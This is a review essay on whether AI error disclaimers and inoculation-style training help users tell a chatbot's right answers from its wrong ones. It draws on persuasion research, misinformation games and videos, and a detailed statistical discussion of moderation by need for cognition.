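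A delay between warning and message gives people time to think of objections, but they have to want to use it. Across all the experiments, a delay made no consistent difference to resistance. It did increase resistance (by 0.34) in the three experiments that compared a delay of two to ten minutes with no delay on topics that mattered to the participants.

People draw their objections from what they already know. A student who hears that fees should rise can object from the experience of paying them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the answer, so they may have no basis for an objection. They also don't get a ten-minute interval, because the answer appears within seconds. Many users therefore see a disclaimer when they have little time, little knowledge and often little at stake, the conditions in which forewarning had the least effect in these experiments.

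### Correcting for a suspected bias

People can respond to a warning without arguing with the message. If they suspect that something has swayed them, such as a speaker's charm, they can adjust their opinion to compensate. Duane Wegener and Petty described this in the *flexible correction model*. In this model, people correct only if they notice a possible bias, want to remove it and are able to. They then rely on their own beliefs about the bias's direction and strength. In *The Flexible Correction Model*, Chien, Wegener and colleagues (2014) call these beliefs naive theories of bias.

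Naive theories can be wrong. Suppose a likeable speaker adds one point to a listener's rating of a proposal. Subtracting one point removes the bias, but subtracting two leaves the rating one point too low. If the listener had paid no attention to the speaker's charm, any correction makes the rating less accurate. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes a 1994 review of attempts to make people aware of biasing information. In some studies awareness removed the bias, but in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

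Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, tested whether people who correct for bias also examine a message more closely. Participants considered strong or weak arguments from a likeable or a dislikeable source. Without instructions to correct, they agreed more with the likeable source. When the researchers asked them to remove any bias from their judgements, this difference disappeared, but they did not become more responsive to the quality of the arguments. Petty and colleagues infer that the effort people put into correcting is separate from the effort they put into examining a message.

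This is the clearest reason in the persuasion literature to doubt that a disclaimer improves judgement. A user could take the warning seriously, try to trust the chatbot less, and still be no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests that telling people to correct for bias can make careful thinkers overcorrect. The source's likeability had influenced participants who were not thinking much about the message, and the instruction to correct removed that influence. Participants who were thinking carefully hadn't been influenced, but they corrected anyway. By analogy, a disclaimer could lead users who already judge AI answers well to reject some correct answers they would otherwise have accepted.

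AI errors are also harder to correct for than a speaker's charm. A listener knows that charm makes a proposal seem better than it is and can adjust for it, but a user who suspects a date is wrong doesn't know whether it is too early or too late. The user can only look it up, discard it or use it with less confidence.

### Rival predictions for AI warnings

These theories lead to different predictions about who benefits from a disclaimer.

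| How the warning might work | Users with a high NFC | Users with a low NFC |
|---|---|---|
| It gives direction to thinking that people already do | Get better at telling right answers from wrong | Hardly change |
| It gives people a reason to think | Hardly change, as they were already thinking | Get better at telling right answers from wrong, if they know enough |
| It is a simple cue to distrust the AI | Hardly change, as they go by the content | Accept fewer answers, right and wrong alike |
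| It makes people correct for trusting too much | May overcorrect and reject more right answers | Accept fewer answers, right and wrong alike |

The results on personal stakes favour the idea that a warning directs thinking that people already do. If warnings instead gave people a reason to think, they should have worked well on topics that people didn't care about, where there was most room for extra thinking, but the average effect on those topics was almost zero. This suggests that disclaimers should help users with a high need for cognition (NFC) most. However, people can have a stake in a topic without enjoying thinking. Wood and Quinn did not compare people by NFC, and much of the research they combined is older than the questionnaire that measures it. The prediction about NFC is therefore an extrapolation from one source of motivation to another.

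If users with a low need for cognition (NFC) accept fewer wrong answers after a warning, how often they accept right answers should show whether they are thinking more or simply distrusting the chatbot.

### Where the analogy with persuasion breaks down

Briñol, Cárdaba and colleagues (2015), in *La advertencia del intento persuasivo en contextos publicitarios*, list several explanations for why warnings of persuasive intent work. People may feel that their freedom to think as they like is under threat, find a source with an obvious motive less credible, or counterargue more. Some of these reasons for resistance don't apply to a chatbot that gets a birthday wrong, because it isn't trying to persuade anyone. The warning "Gemini can make mistakes" implies no motive, so it gives users little to resent. The situation is closer to persuasion when a chatbot defends a false answer under questioning,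 as the one in the survival-ranking experiment by Liu and colleagues did.

Disclaimers also contain less information than most of the warnings in these experiments, since they give neither the topic of the next answer nor the position it will take. In three experiments that Wood and Quinn analysed separately, people learned only the topic of a coming message, and their attitudes before the message barely changed (*d* = 0.11, not significant). A permanent disclaimer also stays on the screen for every answer, whereas participants in the experiments got their warning within 15 minutes of one particular message.

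The greatest difference between these studies and chatbot use is whether people have an opinion to defend. Wood and Quinn included only messages that opposed what participants already believed, so participants could resist by keeping their opinion. A person who asks a chatbot for a fact often has no prior opinion about it. Rejecting the chatbot's response leaves them without an answer, which makes accepting it more attractive whether or not they were warned.

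Even a warning of persuasive intent doesn't always produce resistance. Briñol and colleagues showed 118 psychology students six pictures of a girl running through a house and eating a yogurt. Half saw the pictures in order and half saw them scrambled. The pictures were introduced as either an advertisement or a story. When the pictures were scrambled, students who were told they were an advertisement liked the yogurt more than those who were told they were a story. Briñol and colleagues suggest that people who couldn't make sense of the pictures used the label to interpret them, and assumed an advertisement must show something good. The students had an interest in advertising and marketing, so other people might react differently. But the experiment shows that people can use a warning to make sense of a confusing message as well as to doubt it.

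### Need for cognition and warnings outside AI

Some researchers have studied how personality relates to warnings, though not warnings about AI. The closest study is *Need for Cognition: An Individual Differences Approach to Understanding Warning Effectiveness* (1998), which looked at product warnings. Participants read safety warnings, some of which included injury statistics. Those with a higher need for cognition recalled more of the warnings with statistics and rated all the warnings as more important. This supports the view that warnings appeal most to people who like thinking. The study measured only ratings and memory, so it doesn't show that those people behaved more safely.

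The evidence on labels for social media posts is less direct. Kaufman, Broukhim and Haupt (2025), in *WARNING This Contains Misinformation*, surveyed 132 online workers and 112 undergraduates about tags that mark content as possibly false. Attitudes to the tags, and how people said they responded to them, varied with political orientation, trust in medical scientists and need for closure (wanting a definite answer). Need for closure is a different trait from NFC, so these results offer little evidence on whether people who enjoy thinking respond better. They do suggest that people's reactions to a warning depend partly on what they think of whoever backs it.

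Lee and Chung (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Thinking Smart*, measured NFC directly in a study of 988 people judging news articles. Without evidence to the contrary, participants were more likely to call an article true than false. Fact-checks that declared a claim false changed their judgements more than fact-checks that confirmed one. The participants most receptive to the fact-checks were high in both NFC and cognitive reflection, the habit of getting past a tempting wrong answer. The people best equipped to check claims themselves therefore made the most use of someone else's checking. This finding concerns the two traits combined, so it should not be credited to NFC alone.

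Other people can benefit from such verdicts too. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 people saw true and false news posts, with or without warning labels on most of the false ones. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% on average, and about 13% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. But these labels were attached to specific posts, so the result may not carry over to a general disclaimer.

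## What inoculation research predicts

A forewarning tells people that someone may mislead them but leaves them to think of counterarguments themselves. Inoculation gives the same warning and supplies some of the counterarguments. If warnings fail to help low-effort users because those users don't think of counterarguments, inoculation should help them more than a disclaimer does.

### A weakened attack, refuted in advance

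William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains that the treatment usually has two parts: a warning that people's attitudes will be attacked, and an advance refutation of the arguments the attack will use. The warning makes people feel threatened, which gives them a reason to defend their view. The refutation weakens the hostile argument, as a vaccine contains a weakened virus, and shows people how to answer it.

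McGuire began with truisms, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Hardly anyone disputes these, so people get no practice defending them. In an early experiment by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, some students read arguments that supported a truism, while others read objections to it together with refutations. All the students then read an attack on the truism. Those who had read the refuted objections held on to their belief better than those who had read only supporting arguments.

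The warning "Gemini can make mistakes" contains a mild version of the threat but no refutation. It doesn't show users a mistake or explain how they could have recognised it.

### Teaching techniques by game and video

McGuire's method requires someone to know in advance which false claim people will encounter. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and their colleagues avoid this requirement by teaching people the techniques that many false claims share. In their online game *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, players act as producers of fake news and build a following using six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories.

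In 2019 Roozenbeek and van der Linden published results from about 14,000 players who rated the same five news items before and after the game. The study had no comparison group. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reports that players' reliability ratings fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations for the three fake items and changed by at most 0.04 for the two true items.

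The same researchers later tested a quicker treatment with stronger methods in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022). They made five 90-second videos, each of which warns viewers about one technique, explains why it misleads and gives harmless examples, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. About 1,080 Americans took part in each of five experiments. Half watched the video and half watched one about freezer burn. They then rated ten social media posts, each shown at random in a manipulative or neutral version. The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, on discernment, which is the gap between a person's ratings of the two kinds of post.

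| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos most improved the skill they taught directly. Their effects on whom viewers trusted and what they shared were usually less than half as large, so some viewers apparently recognised a trick without thinking less of the post. Viewers also became more confident in their judgments of manipulative posts. In four of the five experiments, their confidence rose more than their ability to judge trustworthiness.

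Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers saw a single headline and had to say which technique it used, if any. The researchers compared 11,432 of these answers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the videos. Viewers did better, but the effect (*h* = 0.09) fell just short of 0.10, which the team had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. An *h* of 0.09 is at most about five extra correct answers per 100 people, though that is still cheap at five cents a view. But every headline in the test used a technique, so viewers could also have scored better just because they had become more inclined to see manipulation everywhere.

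### Better judgement or more suspicion

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham made this objection to the games using the inoculation researchers' own data. They reanalysed five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19, to separate discrimination (telling true from false) from the response criterion (overall readiness to accept).

Players had rated each item on a seven-point scale. The reanalysis treats each point in turn as the cut-off for accepting an item, which gives a series of hit rates and false alarm rates. Plotting one against the other produces a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. For the criterion, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham average this quantity over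 the cut-offs:

$$B''_D = \frac{(1-\mathrm{HR})(1-\mathrm{FAR}) - \mathrm{HR}\cdot\mathrm{FAR}}{(1-\mathrm{HR})(1-\mathrm{FAR}) + \mathrm{HR}\cdot\mathrm{FAR}}$$

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a person rejects more of everything. Three of the reanalysed datasets show the pattern.

| Group | People | Discrimination, before and after | Criterion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
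| *Bad News* players, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News* players, 2020 | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Comparison group, 2020 | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!* players, 2021 | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Comparison group, 2021 | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

Discrimination barely changed. In the *Go Viral!* study, which had a comparison group, most of the small gain appeared in that group too. The criterion shifted much more among players than in the comparison group. These players resemble User A in the earlier example, who responded to a warning by rejecting more answers, both correct and incorrect.

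*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent test with the same result. Four student teams each repeated one of the original experiments with more true items, with 353 participants in all. The game lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51. In their analysis, the game was about eight times as likely to have no effect on how well players told true tweets from false ones as to have one.

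One of several replies from inoculation researchers is that the suspicion comes from the tests. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, points out that people may become more sceptical when a study shows them mostly false items. Graham and colleagues used three false tweets for every true one. But their comparison group, who played Tetris, rated the same mix and shifted far less, so the mix alone can't explain the result.

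Another reply is to improve the games. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added practice with feedback. Discernment rose, mainly because players got better at recognising real news, which they can't practise in a game that shows only fakes.

The most ambitious reply to the critics is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, far more data than the critics had, and found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. However, Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all the data come from one extended research group. If that group's fake items have unrealistically clear signs of being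 fake, all 33 experiments share the flaw, and pooling them doesn't remove it.

A second large analysis conflicts with the first. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combines individual data from 30,530 people in 30 experiments. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but did not improve their discrimination. Paying people for right answers improved their discrimination without changing their criterion. So some participants could already have told true from false better if they had made more effort, which fits Shaw and Nave's finding that payment and feedback led people to reject more wrong AI answers.

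An older meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, supports the inoculation researchers' view. It found that inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible (−0.36) and real information as more credible (0.20), whereas blanket suspicion would have lowered both ratings.

The dispute remains open, but the objection seems stronger against the games than against the videos. In the video experiments, manipulative and neutral posts were equally likely to appear, and the discernment score is the difference between their ratings, so an equal drop in both ratings would not change the score. Those experiments show that people can learn to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. This is a different skill from telling true from false, because some of the manipulative posts made no false claim.

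### Whether effortful thinkers gain more

Roozenbeek and colleagues checked whether the videos worked better for some people than for others. They looked at education, political ideology, age, numeracy, cognitive reflection and other traits, including actively open-minded thinking in a sixth experiment. None of these consistently changed the effect.

This is evidence against the view that only effortful thinkers can be protected. A short, funny video that explains a trick seems to take so little effort to follow that most people can use it. But Roozenbeek and colleagues didn't measure need for cognition (NFC), and cognitive reflection is a poor substitute for it.

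They also paid their laboratory participants to take part. On YouTube, where users could skip the advertisement, the videos reached about 5.4 million people, and about 967,000 (18%) watched for at least 30 seconds. Most people skip advertisements regardless of their NFC, so those who watched didn't necessarily have a high NFC. But a treatment that works equally well on everyone who finishes it can still mostly benefit the kind of people who are willing to finish it. This problem is more likely with a 15-minute game that players have to seek out than with a video that starts by itself.

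The 30-experiment analysis casts some doubt on whether everyone gains equally. After an intervention, people with more education and more analytical thinking showed better discrimination, although they also became stricter. The analysis covers several kinds of intervention besides inoculation, so it doesn't directly contradict the result for the videos. But it does mean we can't assume that teaching people about misinformation generally benefits everyone equally.

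### Fading and boosters

The YouTube viewers answered their question a median of 18 hours after the video, and Roozenbeek and colleagues could not follow them for longer. The effect was much smaller than in the laboratory, but the two settings differed in many ways besides the delay.

Maertens and colleagues (2021), whose data Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed, followed *Bad News* players for longer. Players who took regular tests still rated fake news as less reliable three months later. Among players who took no tests in between, the effect was no longer significant after two months. The tests seem to have worked as boosters, perhaps by making people recall what they had learned. But when Modirrousta-Galian and Higham averaged over all the later tests, they found no reliable gain in discrimination in either experiment, so some of the lasting effect was probably suspicion.

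A booster can be very short. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* cites earlier evidence that 15-second videos help as reminders. Its own tests compared 50-second and 20-second videos. All three 50-second videos improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. The 20-second versions helped people name the technique but mostly failed to improve their ability to tell the posts apart. Twenty seconds may be too short to explain a technique, even if it is long enough to remind someone of an earlier explanation. A permanent disclaimer is even shorter, and most users have had no earlier lesson for it to remind them of.

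### Errors without a technique

All of this training depends on false claims looking different from true ones. Propaganda often looks different because its authors want to provoke anger or fear. But when DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, its answers were only dates, with no scapegoating, false dichotomy or emotional language. Blanchard and colleagues point out that correct and hallucinated answers can share the same fluency, confidence and coherence. Someone who has learned to spot manipulation may therefore find no sign of it in a hallucinated answer.

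Some AI errors follow patterns, such as invented references and oddly precise statistics. A lesson could teach people to look for these by showing them a fabricated citation and explaining how to expose it. That would be close to inoculation in McGuire's sense.

Good answers also contain references and precise numbers. In an invented example, 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a suspicious feature appears in 12 of the wrong answers (60%) and 24 of the right ones (30%). Rejecting all 36 would discard two right answers for every error avoided, whereas looking them up could catch 12 of the 20 errors with about a third of the work of checking every answer. The lesson is therefore useful to people who will check, but it may harm people who use it as an excuse to dismiss an answer.

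People also have to apply the lesson without being reminded. In most inoculation experiments, participants answer a question under each post about whether it is manipulative or trustworthy, but chatbot users see no such question. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) examined whether training about emotional manipulation helps people spot it unprompted in a feed, and found that it helped only to a limited extent. This is discouraging for AI errors, which give a distracted reader even less to notice than emotional manipulation does.

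### Discrediting the AI in advance

If the errors don't look alike, an inoculation could target their source instead. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They used a one-sided article, written mostly by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone.

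In the first experiment, 603 Americans read either this article or an unrelated one. Among those who knew the misleading article came from ChatGPT, one group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and can produce falsehoods. Another group saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Everyone then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information and how much they agreed with statements, for example that lower taxes for high earners would benefit all of society.

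The passage lowered people's trust in AI in general, but not their agreement with the claims in the AI-written article (p = 0.60). The disclaimer did not lower agreement either (p = 0.64). For both, the data favoured no effect on agreement by nearly six to one.

The second experiment, with 620 people, used a longer passage that described how AI tools invent experts, statistics and quotations. The article contained such inventions, including a fictitious professor. Spearing and colleagues also tested a debunking, shown after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it listed criticisms of the theory.

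| Treatment in the second experiment | Effect on agreement with the article's claims |
|---|---|
| Passage discrediting AI, before the article | *d* = 0.25 reduction, not significant (p = 0.07) |
| Debunking, after the article | *d* = 0.36 reduction (p = 0.008) |
| Both | Agreement no longer clearly above that of people who never read the claims |

The first row is less negative than it looks, because the passage may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to confirm, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of the debunking (p = 0.41). But the combination worked better than either treatment alone, which suggests that distrust of the source becomes more useful once people have something specific to object to. Spearing and colleagues think their participants knew too little about economics to find the flaws themselves. Forewarned people face the same obstacle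 when they lack the knowledge to argue back.

Although Spearing and colleagues call the passage an inoculation, it refuted none of the article's arguments. In McGuire's terms, it was closer to a long, well-explained threat. The experiments also didn't pair the passage with an accurate AI article, so they can't show whether lower trust would have harmed readers when the AI was right.

Discrediting the source also did not strengthen warnings about deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos), according to the title of *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*.

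### Three kinds of training compared

Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, compared lessons directly by assigning 378 adults in Taiwan to four groups. The first group learned how AI systems work and why they fabricate things, and practised spotting invented citations and terminology. The second learned to use fact-checking websites. The third received an "emotional inoculation" about fear appeals, false urgency and exaggerated promises. The fourth read about travel. The lessons took 15 to 20 minutes, and participants judged six health messages before and after.

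Emotional inoculation raised accuracy by 11.6 percentage points more than the lesson on AI and 6.8 points more than the lesson on fact-checking. It also made the judgements feel easier, lowering ratings of mental effort by 1.27 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.67 after the lesson on fact-checking and 0.39 after the lesson on AI. If low-effort users give up because checking is tiring, emotional inoculation may help more of them to keep checking.

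Different lessons also seemed to suit different people. Among participants who scored low on a critical thinking questionnaire, emotional inoculation beat the lesson on AI by 11.7 points. Among high scorers, fact-checking and emotional inoculation did about equally well, with gains of 15.8 and 14.2 points. But the overall test of whether the lessons' effects depended on critical thinking was not significant (p = 0.089), so this is weak evidence at most. The questionnaire measured a self-reported habit of weighing evidence, which is related to NFC but not the same.

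The larger problem is that "accuracy" in the study seems to have meant telling AI-written misinformation from human-written misinformation. All the messages were false. GPT-4 wrote half, and the rest were adapted from false messages that people had circulated. Someone could master this task without getting any better at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Oddly, a lesson on emotional tricks helped most, even though Chen and Chiu had matched the two kinds of message for their persuasion strategies and the lesson on AI covered the features that set them apart.

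## How to tell whether a warning helps one group more

The most direct evidence that warnings about AI errors favour people who enjoy thinking comes from an online experiment with 208 Korean adults. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (Hwang and Jeong, 2025) found that a forewarning about AI hallucination reduced acceptance of AI-generated misinformation by 0.45 standard deviations (p = 0.001), so a typical warned participant accepted less misinformation than about 67% of unwarned participants. The warning did not reduce acceptance of true information (p = 0.91). Its effect on misinformation was larger among participants with a strong preference for effortful thinking than among those with a weak one (p < 0.01).

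Persuasion research would predict this pattern if warnings direct thinking that people already do. But 208 people is a small sample for comparing a warning's effects across groups, so how much the warning helped each group is still very uncertain.

### Preference for effortful thinking

Hwang and Jeong's term for the trait matches the name of a six-statement section of the Comprehensive Thinking Styles Questionnaire. The section's developers regard it as a counterpart of need for cognition (NFC), and its statements about not enjoying thinking and avoiding situations that require it closely resemble statements on the NFC scale. *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, a study of decisions based on forecasts, also used the questionnaire.

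Two others are about skill, which they describe as being bad at complicated problems and at careful reasoning. The developers also started from the statements in 15 existing questionnaires and kept only those that correlated with cognitive reflection. So a high score probably reflects some ability as well as enjoyment.

If Hwang and Jeong used this section, its wording creates another problem. All six statements describe a dislike of thinking or a lack of skill at it, so people who agree with everything will get low scores, whereas on the full NFC scale their agreement largely cancels out. These people may also accept false information whether or not they saw a warning. That alone could make a warning seem to work less well on people who dislike thinking.

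Other thinking traits are poor substitutes for NFC. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, found that people high in actively open-minded thinking were worse than others at judging whether the AI's plans and drafts contained errors (odds ratio 0.72). This is unexpected, because people high in this trait are willing to weigh evidence against their own beliefs, which ought to protect them from AI errors.

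### The number that matters

Researchers usually test for moderation, a difference in an intervention's effect between people who differ on some trait, with this model:

$$\text{outcome} = b_0 + b_1 W + b_2 T + b_3 (W \times T)$$

Here the outcome is how strongly a person rejects misinformation, in standard deviations. *W* is 1 for people who saw the warning and 0 for the others. *T* is the person's score on the trait, in standard deviations above or below the average.

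| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b₀ | How strongly an unwarned person with an average trait score rejects misinformation |
| b₁ | The warning's effect on a person with an average trait score |
| b₂ | How much more an unwarned person rejects misinformation for each extra standard deviation of the trait |
| b₃ | How much the warning's effect grows for each extra standard deviation of the trait |

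The warning's effect on a person with score T is b₁ + b₃T. If b₃ is zero, the warning helps everyone equally, however large b₁ and b₂ are. If b₃ is positive, it helps people with a high score more, and if b₃ is negative, it helps them less. The claim that warnings work mainly on people who enjoy thinking is therefore a claim about b₃.

A finding that a trait predicts who makes mistakes is evidence about b₂. For example, Dolan (2025) reports in *New study links cognitive style to health misinformation detection* that NFC was the strongest predictor of who spotted health disinformation on social media, but this does not determine b₃.

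### What 208 people can reveal

The precision of b₃ depends mainly on the number of participants. Suppose that half of them see the warning, and that people with the same trait score and the same treatment still differ from one another by about one standard deviation. The standard error of b₃, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is then

$$\mathrm{SE}(b_3) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{208 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1}} \approx 0.14.$$

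The quarter is the variance of *W* when *W* is 1 for half the participants and 0 for the other half. The final 1 is the variance of the trait. The same formula gives the standard error of the warning's average effect. Dividing 0.45 by 0.14 gives about 3.2, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. Hwang and Jeong report the same value, so these assumptions seem to fit their experiment.

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires the true value to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors, and the other 0.84 limits the chance that the estimate falls below that threshold to one in five. With 208 people, b₃ would have to be about 0.39.

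That is a very large difference for a personality trait to make. The table compares it with a smaller one, and the average effect is 0.45 in both cases.

| | b₃ = 0.39 | b₃ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning's effect one standard deviation above the average | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Effect at the average | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Effect one standard deviation below the average | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Chance that 208 people produce a significant result | 80% | 19% |
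| People needed for an 80% chance | About 210 | About 1,400 |

In the first column, the warning greatly helps people who enjoy thinking and barely helps people who don't. In the second, it clearly helps both groups, but helps people who enjoy thinking twice as much. An experiment with 208 people can reliably detect only the first pattern.

The first pattern also oddly implies that the warning would make about one person in eight accept *more* misinformation. Because the model is a straight line, the warning's effect reaches zero at about 1.15 standard deviations below the average and turns negative below that. The effect may level off at low scores, or the true b₃ may be smaller than 0.39.

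### Why the estimate is probably too high

With a standard error of 0.14, an estimate of b₃ has to be at least 0.36 to reach p < 0.01, as Hwang and Jeong's did. Their result therefore implies an effect of at least 0.81 for people one standard deviation above the average and at most 0.09 for people one standard deviation below it. The true difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because small experiments that find a significant interaction tend to exaggerate it.

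Suppose the true b₃ is 0.15 and many teams run the same experiment with 208 people. Their estimates will mostly fall between −0.12 and 0.42. Only estimates above about 0.27 count as significant evidence that the warning gives more help to people who enjoy thinking, so every team that finds such evidence will overestimate b₃ by at least 80%. The average significant estimate will be about 0.35, more than twice the true value. If journals and readers mostly notice the significant results, warnings will appear to do almost nothing for low-effort users, even though in this example they have a worthwhile effect.

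The result is still evidence that some moderation exists. A positive estimate with p < 0.01 is about 14 times as likely if b₃ is 0.15 as if it is zero. This ratio assumes the researchers planned a single test. If a team tests five unrelated traits and none of them matters, it still has a 23% chance of finding at least one with p < 0.05. Choosing between several ways of scoring the outcome or excluding participants can raise that chance further.

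The effect on people who dislike thinking is even less certain than b₃, because it combines the errors in two estimates. If the estimate of b₃ was 0.36, the estimated effect for people one standard deviation below the average is 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.29 to 0.48. The warning could have backfired on these participants, or it could have helped them as much as it helped the average person.

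The finding on true information is also imprecise. A p-value of 0.91 implies that the two groups accepted true information almost equally, but the confidence interval extends to about 0.29 standard deviations in one direction. The warning could therefore have made participants noticeably more suspicious of true information without the experiment detecting it.

An average change of zero could also hide changes in opposite directions. Participants who enjoy thinking might have rejected more true information after the warning while the others rejected less. To show that the warning made people who enjoy thinking better judges, and not just more suspicious, researchers need to test whether b₃ differs between false and true information. This comparison takes even more participants than estimating b₃ for false information alone.

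### Common mistakes in comparing groups

Comparing p-values from separate tests of each group can mislead, because it doesn't test the difference between the two effects. Suppose a warning has an effect of 0.50 (p = 0.01) among 104 people with a high NFC and 0.30 (p = 0.13) among 104 people with a low NFC. The warning seems to work only for the first group, but the difference between the effects is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.28, so chance could easily explain it (p = 0.47). In Petty and Cacioppo's 1979 forewarning experiment, by contrast, the gap between students with and without a personal stake is larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

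Researchers also often split people at the median into a "high" and a "low" group. Splitting them this way treats someone just above the median the same as the most enthusiastic thinker in the sample, but differently from someone just below the median. If the trait follows a normal curve, the split loses about as much information as discarding 36% of the participants, which would reduce a sample of 208 people to 132. A researcher who chooses the dividing line after seeing the data can also pick the one that gives the largest difference.

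The limits of a rating scale can create a false appearance of moderation. Suppose people rate their belief in a false answer from 1 to 7, and a warning lowers everyone's belief by the same amount. Some participants with low NFC believe the answer so firmly that they still choose 7 after the warning, while participants with high NFC move from 5 to 4. The warning appears to work only on the second group because the scale stops at 7, which hides the drop in the first group's belief.

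A warning can't help much when people already accept few wrong answers. If people with a high need for cognition (NFC) accept only 5% of them, a warning can lower their rate by at most five percentage points, while people who accept 40% can improve much more. The students Pitts and colleagues tested accepted most of the chatbot's errors, so a warning in that setting could reduce the rate a lot. It could do much less in an experiment with obvious errors, because people would reject most of them without a warning.

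Researchers commonly compare percentages in two ways, and in this invented example, the answer to who benefits more depends on which one they use.

| | Low NFC | High NFC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted without the warning | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong answers accepted with the warning | 82% | 40% |
| Fall in percentage points | 8 | 10 |
| Fall in the odds of accepting | 49% | 33% |

People with a high NFC gain more in percentage points (the risk difference), while people with a low NFC gain more in odds. Both calculations are correct, but percentage points are more useful for deciding whether to rely on a warning, because they measure how many wrong answers it stops people accepting. Many researchers analyse yes-or-no decisions with logistic regression, which works in odds, so their b₃ can have the opposite sign from the difference in percentage points.

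### Traits that stand in for something else

Experiments randomly assign people to see a warning or not, but they can't randomly assign need for cognition (NFC), which is how much a person enjoys thinking. People with a high NFC also tend to have more education, and they may know more about the topic. If a warning works better on them, their knowledge could be the reason.

When a warning seems to help people high in need for cognition (NFC) more, ability is a particularly likely alternative explanation. In two studies of corrections to misinformation, people with higher fluid intelligence changed their attitudes more after a correction, while NFC made no significant difference. Researchers often add ability to the model as a control variable, but this only accounts for able people rejecting more misinformation in general. To account for the warning working better on them, the model also needs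 a term for the warning multiplied by ability.

Replacing the questionnaire with reasoning puzzles doesn't solve the problem. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* compares the NFC scale with three kinds of task. It points out that performance on such puzzles may depend on ability rather than effort, since some people give the right answer as quickly as others give the tempting wrong one.

Inattention can produce a similar illusion. Suppose 20% of participants click through a survey without reading it. The warning has an effect of 0.56 on the people who read it and none on the others, so the average effect is 0.45. Suppose the careless participants also agree with every statement on a questionnaire about enjoyment of thinking, and agreement lowers the score. They will appear to dislike thinking. The warning will then seem to work less well on people who dislike thinking, even if enjoyment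 of thinking makes no difference among participants who read the survey.

Removing careless participants fixes this example but may hide a real problem. Outside an experiment, people who dislike effort may skip the warning, which could be the main reason it doesn't help them. It would be better to record who read the warning and report the results with and without those who didn't. If the warning works equally well on everyone who reads it, a designer could help low-effort users by making it harder to miss, but that won't be enough if they read it and still don't benefit.

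### Looking for a second result

No published study seems to have repeated Hwang and Jeong's experiment with the same trait. Basu and Huynh (2026) cite it in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review of 44 studies, and conclude that ways of communicating with users have "modest but meaningful effects" on how well people detect hallucinations, but this conclusion is about average effects. The review by Blanchard and colleagues has a table that sorts experiments by setting, type of cue and outcome, with no column for differences between users.

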